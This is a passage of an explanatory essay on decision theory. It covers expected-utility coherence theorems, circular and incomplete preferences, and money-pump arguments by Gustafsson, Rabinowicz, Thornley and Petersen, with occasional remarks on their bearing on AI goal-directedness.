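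The gap also matters for predicting what a machine will do next. *Math for AI safety* notes that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A delivery drone that sets a pizza down on a busy road may have a harmless goal and a faulty map, or a harmful goal and an accurate map. Correcting the map would fix the problem only in the first case. The theorems also don't show how the drone makes its decisions. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Expected utility agent* warns that an agent that "can be viewed as" an expected-utility maximiser need not work like one inside.

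### When the outcome is a whole history

The outcomes so far have been simple, such as how much of the forest survives, but the four axioms apply to outcomes of any kind, including the agent's whole history of observations and actions. For any fixed rule for choosing actions, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent follows the rule throughout, and 0 to every other history. Following the rule then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, so every such rule maximises some utility function.

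AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes how the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this fact, which others had noticed before him. Even a creature that only twitches maximises the expected value of a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. So proving that an AI system will maximise expected utility does not by itself show that it will pursue goals in any ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones.

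This is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented as maximising expected utility, because Thornley is discussing an agent's preferences over a given set of outcomes, whereas Shah starts from its behaviour and lets the outcomes be anything. A trust that can't rank trees against the safety of firefighters will still do something when it has to choose, and a utility function over histories can assign the highest utility to whatever it does.

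*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object in the universe maximises some utility function, but argues that only some objects are worth describing that way. When it is useful to treat something as an expected-utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. For example, "it wants to win" helps us predict a chess program's moves in games it has never played. The twitching creature's utility function is just a list of its twitches, so we couldn't write it down without already knowing what the creature will do. On this view, calling something an expected-utility maximiser does say something substantive, namely that the description helps us predict its behaviour, but it doesn't imply that the creature should stop twitching.

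### Which differences may count

Some details do belong in the description of an outcome. The tea shopper buys more of whichever tea is more expensive that day. If the shopper wants to impress guests, they may care about the price of the tea as well as the amount. Four packets at $2 each are then a different outcome from four packets at $1 each, and the two purchases no longer conflict.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) treats regret in a similar way. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair of options divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so these preferences violate independence if only money counts. But winning nothing may feel worse to someone who has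 turned down a certain $3,000. Koch and colleagues show that preferences that depend on what the rejected option would have paid can satisfy all four axioms, once each outcome's description includes that information.

But if any detail can make two outcomes different, the axioms rule out no behaviour, so Gustafsson treats outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He applies this rule to a traveller who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but the traveller may think that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson allows staying at home to count as two different outcomes here, because it is rational to care about cowardice. But he thinks it is irrational to care about which alternatives were available when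 nothing else of importance depends on it.

The rule also prevents some agents from escaping a money pump. Suppose an agent refuses a trade it would otherwise want because, given its earlier trades, accepting would mean it had been exploited. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because the earlier loss is a sunk cost. He says the same about sticking to a plan merely because one adopted it. He admits that such limits on what people may rationally prefer depart from purely formal decision theory.

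But someone might hate being exploited as much as the traveller hates being a coward. To call one preference rational and the other irrational, we need a view about what is worth caring about, and the axioms don't provide one.

Koch and colleagues discuss a dispute that shows how much can depend on that view. Two critics, Gelman and Mikhaeil, imagined someone who has to play Russian roulette with either a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. The player values surviving with the first gun at 1 when the second would have killed them, but values surviving with the second at only 0.5 when the first would have killed them. If the two guns' results are independent, the player prefers the deadlier gun, which seems absurd.

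Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who must release defendants or impose cash bail. Suppose 1/6 of the defendants would be rearrested if released and 1/7 if given cash bail. On the same assumption of independence, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14 percent of defendants and causes one for about 12 percent. A judge who thinks that causing harm is twice as bad as failing to prevent it would release them, and many people would find this reasonable. The judge's preferences have the same mathematical form as the roulette player's, so no axiom about that form could permit one and forbid the other.

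Another option is to let each agent's concerns determine which differences count. This avoids telling agents what to want, but then nobody can tell whether an agent has broken an axiom without knowing what it cares about. The tea shopper's purchases are inconsistent if the shopper cares only about tea and money, but not if the shopper also wants to impress guests.

More detailed outcomes are also harder to test. The axioms would have to cover the traveller's preference between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". No one could face that choice, because if mountaineering is available, Rome is not the only alternative.

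## Circular preferences and the money pump

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from transitive preferences and gives no reason for having them. The best-known argument for transitivity concerns preferences that run in a circle. In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes imagined an academic choosing among three posts:

- A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year;
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500;
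- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because an extra $500 doesn't make up for a lower rank. But the academic also prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 does.

Preferences can be circular even when each one is a sensible response to what the agent sees. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, gives Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. A shopper can't tell similar shades apart, but for each colour, one pair of boxes has noticeably different shades. If the shopper prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its blue ball, and the third to the first for its green ball, these preferences form a circle.

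### The standard pump, and how to escape it

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a version in which the academic already holds contract A. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and the academic pays $20 for each swap. After the three swaps, the academic has the original contract and $60 less.

The argument needs only one payment. Let A⁻ be contract A with $20 less. A⁻ is a "souring" of A, meaning a version slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Suppose the academic prefers A⁻ to B and C to A⁻, and the dean charges only for the last trade.

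Under Gustafsson's conditions, the dean has to announce all three offers in advance. The academic can then use backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and working back to the present:

1. At the third offer, the academic would hold B and would trade it for A⁻.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A⁻, while refusing it leaves the academic with C. The academic prefers C, so would refuse.
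3. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, while refusing it leaves A. The academic prefers C, so accepts.

The academic makes one free trade, stops at C, and is better off than before by their own standards.

To escape the money pump, the academic has to predict their own later choices as well as compare the possible outcomes in advance. Suppose the academic only compares A, A⁻, B and C, rejects only A⁻, and decides to aim for B. After two trades the academic has B, but the dean then offers A⁻, and the academic prefers it to B and pays to switch.

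In 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that foresight doesn't stop, although he and several other philosophers had earlier concluded that foresight defeats the pump, as he argued in 1995. The dean again makes three offers in total, but repeats any offer that the academic refuses. The final contract then depends only on how many trades the academic accepts: none leaves A, one gives C, two give B and three give A⁻. At the last offer, one more trade always leads to a contract the academic prefers. The academic knows this, so the same reasoning applies to the second offer and then to the first. The academic therefore accepts all three and ends up with A⁻.

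### Paying at the start

This pump relies on the questionable assumption that the academic would stay rational, and expect to stay rational, even after an irrational choice. Suppose instead they expect that, after accepting the first trade, they would choose erratically and end up with C. Refusing the trade would lead to B, which they prefer to C, so they should refuse. Accepting would then be a mistake, and it is not absurd to expect more mistakes after the first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find the assumption implausible, since irrational choices are evidence against one's own rationality and might become a habit.

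Their Upfront Money Pump works without the assumption. The academic holds A, and the dean offers A⁻, then B, then C. Accepting any offer ends the series. If the academic refuses all three, he keeps A and pays nothing.

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to | The academic's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A⁻ | B | Accept |
| Second | B | C | Accept |
| Third | C | A | Accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the third offer, the academic would swap A for C. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, and the academic prefers B to C, so they would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and the academic prefers A⁻ to B, so they accept the first offer and pay $20 for a contract they could have kept for free.

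A proof by contradiction supports the same choice with weaker assumptions. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. The academic would then still be rational, and still trust their own rationality, at the second offer. If refusing that offer were rational too, the academic would also be rational at the third and would take C. But the academic prefers B to C, so refusing B would have been a mistake. A rational academic would therefore take B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer then means getting B instead of A⁻, which contradicts the supposition that refusing was rational.

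This proof doesn't require predicting what the academic would do after a mistake, because the choice that backward induction recommends always ends the series. But when the dean repeats his offers, accepting the first trade leads to further choices. To show that accepting is right, we would have to predict those choices, and we can't assume they would be rational until we know that accepting is right.

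The dean can also charge far more than $20 if one more cent never reverses the academic's preferences, however much the academic has already spent. The dean can then add a long series of offers before the last three, each costing a cent more than the one after it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series in which the agent pays just over a million dollars at the first step. The same method works on a circle of any length, with one offer for each option in it.

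Paying at the start is sensible given these preferences, because the academic can't make their later self refuse C. But Gustafsson points out that the circular preferences are the only reason the academic can't keep A without paying. If the academic preferred A to C, they could refuse every offer and keep A.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and the dean offers to swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and, for a small fee, a unit of B for one of A. The agent prefers to accept each offer whatever it does about the others, and accepting all three leaves it with the same goods and less money. The argument works only if the goods come in interchangeable units, which professorships do not, and the agent's preferences don't depend on how many units it already has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that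 accepting one trade must not affect how the agent handles the next.

### The premises

The upfront pump still needs several assumptions:

- **Room for a small cost.** If an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers some souring of A to B. Otherwise, the agent could escape by never paying for anything.
- **Full information.** The agent knows the whole series of offers, and its preferences stay the same throughout.
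- **Decision-tree separability.** Only what the agent can still reach matters to a choice. At the third offer, the academic compares A with C and ignores the offers that have gone.
- **No needless payment.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- **No rational luck.** If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

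Because of the last premise, the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone will run the money pump, though whether anyone does will greatly affect what training corrects.

Critics have objected that such arguments prove too much, because a preference for more money also seems exploitable. Suppose the dean offers an endless series of raises. Each raise looks worth taking, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require accepting every raise, because if it did, an agent that looked ahead would foresee the loss and refuse the first one. This reply defends the preference for more money but doesn't settle when the agent should stop, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer to that question.

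Separability, the most disputed premise, requires only that a lost opportunity does not itself count for or against the options that remain. The post *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this leaves agents with no memory. That overstates the requirement, since the academic may remember every offer and use those memories to predict the dean's behaviour.

### Sticking to a plan

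The philosopher Edward McClennen rejects separability. His resolute agent picks an outcome it finds worth choosing from all those it could reach by some plan, then carries out that plan. Facing the upfront pump, a resolute academic could plan to refuse all three offers and keep A for free. In *Connections*, a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen calls resolute choice a "pragmatically defensible solution" for agents whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility.

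His argument is that the academic who uses backward induction ends up with A⁻, while the resolute academic ends up with A, which both prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the more general view that McClennen shares with David Gauthier. They hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating best serves its concerns, even if that sometimes means performing an act that doesn't best serve them.

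They apply this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Someone who decides each act separately knows they won't drink, so they can't form the intention. A resolute person can form it, collects the million, and then drinks. Many philosophers find it absurd to call the drinking rational.

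Plans seem more clearly useful in Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers one more step, yet he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000. These preferences are circular, and they can ruin him even if nobody exploits them. Michael Bratman answers that the man should choose a stopping point and keep to it, since he would later regret going past it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that he only needs to stop in good time, whether or not he has planned where.

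Gustafsson asks what happens when the resolute academic reaches the third offer, holding A and able to take C:

- The academic may still prefer C and refuse it. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference. The plan made sense as a way to avoid A⁻, but A⁻ is no longer a possible outcome, and the only alternative to following the plan is something the academic likes better.
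- Adopting the plan may have changed the academic's preferences, so that they now favour A over C. The academic then escapes only by giving up the circle, which is what the argument recommends.
- The plan may have made it impossible to accept C. In that case the academic had an extra option at the start, which was to bind themselves. The dean could add a charge for using it.

Some resolute agents might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake. They would then describe the outcomes differently, which raises the earlier problem of which differences between outcomes may count.

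Gustafsson's second point seems the strongest, because one can hardly defend circular preferences by describing an agent that drops them whenever they would make it worse off. McClennen would not accept the first, since he denies that each choice must be judged only by the agent's preferences at the time. The third is also open to dispute. Rabinowicz argues that a resolute agent can deviate at every step and decides each time not to, so its resolve adds no new option to the problem.

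Rabinowicz still doesn't think rationality requires resolve. He treats control over one's later choices as a useful ability that people have to different degrees. But he concludes that an agent may lose money to a pump without being irrational at any moment, which Gustafsson would reject. Suppose a couple share a car. One prefers red to blue and blue to green, while the other prefers green to red. A dealer can charge the first to swap blue for red, the second to swap red for green, and the first to swap green for blue. Neither has circular preferences, and both may know exactly what the dealer is doing. They lose money because neither controls the other's decisions. Rabinowicz thinks, as Christensen did about credences, that a single person's earlier and later selves can be related in much the same way.

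The comparison is weaker for the academic than for the couple, because the academic has the same preferences at every offer and disagrees with nobody. Rabinowicz accepts this difference. He also argues that preferences can be well grounded even if they have bad consequences, as the shopper's preferences about ornaments may be. His joint paper with Gustafsson leaves open whether being exploitable shows that an agent is irrational.

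### Where goals enter

Like the Dutch book, the money pump works only on an agent that cares about something it can give up. Otherwise, there is no souring of A, meaning a version of A that the agent likes less.

An agent that is indifferent to everything has no strict preferences that could form a circle, so it satisfies the norm automatically. Nobody can make it worse off by its own standards, even by taking everything it has. The norm restricts how an agent's preferences fit together but doesn't require it to have any.

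An agent with circular preferences is a harder case if it values nothing that the trades could take from it. Suppose the academic cares only about which of the three contracts they hold, not about cash, time or effort. To them, a contract is just as good with $20 deducted. The dean can lead this academic round the circle, but the academic loses nothing they value. Gustafsson holds that a rational agent who prefers A to B would still prefer A if it came with some small loss, on the grounds that the agent must prefer A by some margin. That may explain why an agent would give up a little of something else it values to get A, but it doesn't explain why the agent must value anything else, so the argument assumes something about the agent's goals.

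The dean might get round this by worsening the academic's odds with each trade, as the bookmaker could with the trust's lawsuit. If the academic considers unemployment worse than all three posts, each trade could carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of no job. The argument then applies to more cases, but it needs an outcome worse than everything in the circle and further assumptions about how the academic values lotteries.

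Some preferences also concern things that nobody can trade. A person might prefer a childhood in Rome to one in Paris, one in Paris to one in London, and one in London to one in Rome. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument assumes the series of offers is possible, and *a confusion about preference orderings* also lists the ability to trade one state of affairs for another among the pump's substantive assumptions.

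Gustafsson proposed a simpler argument in 2013 that needs neither trades nor payments. If the academic has to pick one contract from all three, whichever they pick, there is another they prefer. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that preferences between pairs needn't determine what to choose from a larger set. The academic could treat a three-way choice differently, or choose at random, and be content with the result. Rabinowicz calls a circle "benign" if some option in it is still worth choosing from the whole set, and "vicious" if none is. The 2013 argument therefore works only against agents with vicious circles. The money pump works only if the agent has something to lose, but it works against both kinds of circle because each of its choices requires comparing only two options.

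### From acyclicity to transitivity

Even a successful pump supports only acyclicity, the rule that strict preferences must not form a circle. The transitivity axiom is stronger because it also applies to indifference. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and can't distinguish one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can distinguish one from three and prefers three. The drinker is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, so transitivity requires indifference between one and three. Preferring three violates transitivity but creates no circle of strict preferences, so the upfront pump doesn't work on this drinker.

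Gustafsson first turns the ties into strict preferences by adding small costs. Suppose three lumps cost 2 cents, two lumps cost 1 cent and one lump is free. The drinker may then have these preferences:

- three lumps for 2 cents over one free lump, because of the taste;
- one free lump over two for 1 cent, because they taste the same and one is cheaper;
- two lumps for 1 cent over three for 2 cents, for the same reason.

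These preferences form a full circle, which the dean can exploit. But the argument now assumes that a small cost always breaks indifference, which is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and that a separate money pump works against preferential gaps.

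His other method uses gambles. A spinner stops on red, blue or green, and the drinker gets the number of lumps shown:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gamble 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 on red, and the drinker is indifferent between them on the other colours. In the same way, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 on green, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 on blue. If the drinker prefers any gamble that is better on one possible colour and no worse on the others, their preferences are circular, because they prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1.

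Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts this principle about gambles but doubts that it always applies. If the drinker is certain that the spinner won't stop on red, gamble 1 has no advantage over gamble 2, and the circle breaks. The value of the outcomes might also depend on the event, as money was worth more to the trust after a fire. Mongin imagines a climber choosing among three peaks of different heights. If the climber is very fit next year, all three will be equally dull, and if unfit, all three will be equally horrible. The climber prefers one peak to another only at middling fitness, so gambles that depend on fitness produce no circle.

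One could use a spinner for the climber too. Mongin objects that the climber's fitness would remain uncertain whatever colour came up, so the climber would have no definite preferences given each colour. This objection seems weaker, because if the colour reveals nothing about fitness and the climber doesn't care about colours, the climber should rank the peaks the same way after the spin as before it.

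Both of Gustafsson's methods also assume completeness. Without it, they establish only that an agent that considers each option in a chain at least as good as the next must not strictly prefer the last option to the first. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C, obeys this weaker rule and still violates transitivity.

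## Options an agent cannot rank

An academic who can't rank contract A against contract C also violates completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Such cases seem common. *Money-Pump Arguments* cites Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a choice between caring for your mother and fighting for your country. Someone could think about that choice for years without coming to prefer either option, and it would be odd to conclude that this person was exactly indifferent.

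### Indifference and preferential gaps

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, tells these attitudes apart by asking whether slightly improving one option would make you prefer it. Suppose you have no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, you will prefer that one, so you were indifferent between them. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave you without a preference, in which case you have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

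An agent is indifferent between two options when each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a gap when neither is. Gustafsson points out that these definitions alone make no practical difference, since relabelling all of an expected utility maximiser's indifference as gaps would not make it easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap persists when an option is made worse by some small amount, or soured.

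As in Gustafsson's argument about the coffee drinker, the test assumes that a small change would break a genuine tie. Without that assumption, the test can't distinguish gaps in an agent's preferences from intransitive indifference. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and concludes that they need not reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally.

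Gaps in preference also make utilities less definite. The trust's utility of 0.4 for the strip of trees by the river depended on the trust being indifferent at exactly one chance of winning the lawsuit. Suppose instead that the trust would sue if its chance of winning were above 0.5, would take the strip if it were below 0.3, and has no preference in between. Then no single number describes the strip's value to the trust, just as no single credence described the agent with separate buying and selling prices.

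### "It has to choose something"

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people have often defended completeness by saying that "people, in the end, make choices". On this view, you prefer the album to the egg if you always choose it, and you are indifferent if you sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

Suppose, however, that you choose at random between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, but always choose the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone. If choosing at random meant indifference, the album would be as good to you as the egg alone and as good as the egg plus a dollar. The egg would then be equally good with or without the dollar, but you prefer it with the dollar.

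Savage knew how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness, and worked with the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is always complete, because two options can't each be preferred to the other. But it may not be transitive when an agent can't rank some options. The egg with a dollar is not preferred to the album, and the album is not preferred to the plain egg, yet the egg with a dollar is preferred to the plain egg.

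Forcing people to choose can even make sensible preferences look circular. On three different days, you might take the album over the egg, the egg minus a dollar over the album, and the egg over the egg minus a dollar. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that a consumer with transitive but incomplete preferences may choose in cycles like this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* finds the same difficulty in training language models on human judgements. People who compare two answers usually have to pick one, even if they can't rank them. They may pick differently next time, and a system that learns from their choices will then wrongly model them as reasoning badly.

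One objection to the axiom is that nobody could have an opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson answers that a preference is only a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator can compute the sum of any pair of numbers without storing every sum. This makes the axiom less demanding, but an agent may still fully compare the egg and the album and find no ranking.

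### A pump that permits a loss without forcing it

If choices can't establish completeness, perhaps a money pump can. Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997. You own the egg, and a dealer tells you in advance about two offers. You may swap the egg for the album. If you do, you may then pay one dollar to swap the album back for the egg.

You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you might trade the egg for the album. You also don't prefer the album to the egg with a dollar less, so you might then pay a dollar to trade back. You would end up with the egg you started with and one dollar less.

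But your preferences don't require you to accept. You could keep the egg, or take the album and stop, without going against any preference. In the upfront pump, the academic with circular preferences couldn't refuse any of the offers without refusing something they preferred. This dealer can't count on a profit, because he may only end up exchanging an album for an egg.

### Remembering what one turned down

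To remove even the chance of a loss, Thornley proposes never choosing an option you like less than one you previously turned down. Once you have traded the egg for the album, you refuse to buy the egg back for a dollar. You don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album, so refusing doesn't leave you with something you like less.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, on three assumptions. The agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will get, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against a preference only by forbidding Y and leaving Z, although it prefers Y to Z. The argument then runs:

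1. The policy forbids Y only if the agent likes Y less than something it turned down, such as X.
2. The agent likes Z less than Y and Y less than X, so by transitivity it likes Z less than X.
3. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X. But the agent knew that these would be its options, so it would have taken X instead of coming this far.

The contradiction shows that the case can't arise. The same reasoning extends to longer series of offers.

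Without the assumption about foresight, an agent can become unable to follow the policy. Suppose you give up the egg for the album, an unforeseen fire destroys the album, and the dealer offers you the egg for one dollar or for two. Both options are worse than the egg you gave up, so the policy forbids both, and you can no longer follow it. Thornley, like Gustafsson, doesn't count unforeseeable losses against an agent's preferences.

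### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, but he uses it to derive a stricter rule of caution. His argument has four steps:

1. Giving up the egg and later buying it back is an irrational series of choices for someone who knew about both offers.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational.
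3. Buying the egg back can't be the irrational choice. By decision-tree separability, only what the agent can still reach matters, and keeping the egg for free is no longer possible.
4. Giving up the egg must therefore be the irrational choice. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will actually do later, so giving up the egg is irrational even if the agent then keeps the album.

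Under the resulting rule, an agent must not give up an option if it might later settle for a worse version of that option, unless it prefers the alternative to the worse version. For example, the agent may not swap the egg for the album if the dealer will later offer the egg back for a dollar.

An agent that follows this rule is safe from Chang's pump, but the rule makes it vulnerable to Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump. The agent starts with the egg and knows about all four offers it may receive. The series ends if it accepts one, and it keeps the egg if it refuses all four.

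| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing may lead to | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Egg, less $1 | Egg, less $2, or album | Accept |
| Second | Egg, less $2 | Album | Either |
| Third | Album | Egg, or album, less $1 | Accept |
| Fourth | Album, less $1 | Egg | Either |

You have no preference at the fourth offer, so you might take either option. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving you with the album and a dollar less, with no chance of anything you prefer to the album, so under the rule you accept it. The second offer is then a choice between the egg for two dollars and the album, and you might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying two dollars for the egg, with no chance of anything you prefer to paying one. So under the rule you accept the first offer and pay a dollar for an egg you already own.

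This pump forces the loss only on an agent that obeys the rule of caution. Under Thornley's policy, refusing the first offer means turning down the egg for a dollar, so you will not pay two dollars for it. If you also turn down the album at the third offer, you won't take it with a dollar missing at the fourth. You end up with the egg or the album, pay nothing, and never refuse anything you prefer.

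Rabinowicz rejects the second of the four steps. He treats someone with incomplete preferences as undecided between complete rankings, one of which might put the album above both versions of the egg and another below both. Each trade in Chang's pump is acceptable by one of the rankings, but the two trades together are bad by both, since both put the free egg above the soured one. The series can then be irrational even though neither choice is. Gustafsson replies that a requirement on the whole series can't guide you at any moment if it never rules out the choice you face.

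Thornley's policy conflicts with the third step, because it makes the choice between the remaining options depend on an option that is gone. Gustafsson calls that giving weight to a sunk cost. He also considers an agent that is certain to keep the album because it is certain to follow some tie-breaking rule. In his view, this agent must still be cautious unless departing from its rule would be irrational, and separability implies that it would not be.

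Separability seemed more compelling as an objection to resolute choice, because the resolute academic had to refuse a contract they preferred. The owner of the album has no such preference to override. An agent has to choose somehow, and remembering the egg lets it do so without ever ending up worse off. The rule of caution would stop it from taking the album merely because someone will later make an offer it is certain to decline.

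Gustafsson also makes an assumption about what the agent cares about, namely that if souring the egg leaves the gap open, some souring of the album does too. He notes that someone might have a gap between existing and never having existed, and there seems to be no way to make never having existed slightly worse. He excludes such cases by considering only outcomes an agent might face in some decision.

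### Choosing among whole plans

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea behind Thornley's policy into a general rule and proves what the rule guarantees. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An invulnerable agent also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit it to.

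The rule builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argues that rationality requires Suzumura consistency but not completeness or transitivity. Suzumura consistency is a condition on cycles: if a chain of options leads back to its start, and each is at least as preferred as the next, none of the steps may be a strict preference. Bradley's agent discards every option it likes less than another available one, and then discards anything it considers exactly as good as an option it has discarded. Suppose it can choose among an egg, the same egg with a dollar, a ring it considers exactly as good as the plain egg, and the album. It discards the plain egg and then the ring, but it keeps the album, which it cannot rank against either of them and so does not consider exactly as good.

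Petersen's agent applies this procedure to whole plans. If several plans are still acceptable later, it rules out any that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. In Chang's pump, the agent can end up with the egg, the album or the soured egg. It rules out the soured egg and picks either of the others. At the second offer, it remembers that the egg was once available, so it still rules out the soured egg.

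Petersen proves that such an agent is invulnerable when it knows what each choice will lead to. The result also holds when chance affects what happens, but if the agent makes a new plan at each step, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that predicts its own later choices doesn't need that condition. Bradley's original rule is not enough for an agent that predicts its choices, because the rule compares only the options the agent still has. But when no chance is involved, an agent that follows Bradley's rule and never looks ahead can't be forced into a loss, though it may still end up with one.

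These theorems answer the claim that an agent with gaps must lose. They can't persuade someone who thinks that memory of lost options should never break a tie, because both Petersen's rule and Thornley's policy rely on such memory.

### What an observer would see

Critics have also objected that an agent following such a rule effectively has complete preferences. If you give up the egg for the album and then refuse to buy the egg back for a dollar, you act as you would if you preferred the album. John Wentworth, an AI researcher, argued in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan.

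Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will arrive, but it could as easily have gone to the water. Petersen also describes an agent that can choose among A, an improved version A+, and B, and picks B. If this revealed a preference, the agent would have to pick B again when facing the same choice afresh, but it might take A+. Nor can it be indifferent between B and A+ if it has no preference between B and A. It prefers A+ to A, so if it were indifferent between B and A+, it would have to prefer B to A as well.

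We therefore need more than one run to tell the difference. The choices of a single owner who swaps the egg for the album and keeps the album are consistent with a complete ranking. If we could start many identical owners from the same point, some would keep the egg and refuse the album minus a dollar, while others would take the album and refuse the egg minus a dollar. No single utility function would require both patterns, and if indifference explained the split, adding a dollar to one option would end it.

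An agent's preferences might still become complete in practice as it makes more choices. Thornley accepted that this happens once the agent has had the chance to choose from a wide enough range of options, though that may take very long or never happen. Petersen argues that it can't happen if the agent knows what offers are possible, because its initial plan already covers every contingency. If the agent gets offers it had never thought of, repeated choice can fill some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that some sets of options stay unranked however many choices the agent faces.

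If the objection were right, an agent with gaps in its preferences could still act as well as an agent without them, so completeness would not prevent any loss.

### Would a committee complete its preferences?

Wentworth once held that incomplete preferences are harmless. His post *Why Subagents?* described an agent that won't trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. It argued that if nobody can exploit such an agent, the agent is like a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. A market of traders is an example.

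Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reverse that verdict, crediting the argument to a colleague named Nate. They imagine that John and David must share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least, but they value the toppings in between differently:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they hold a mushroom pizza, John vetoes a swap for anchovy, and if they hold anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. To see how these vetoes leave them worse off, suppose that on half the evenings they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

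| Plan | What they eat | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make neither swap | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Swap mushroom for anchovy only | All anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Swap anchovy for pepperoni only | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Make both swaps | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |

The vetoes lead to the first plan, and both would do better with the last. So they have a reason to sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. They then act as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

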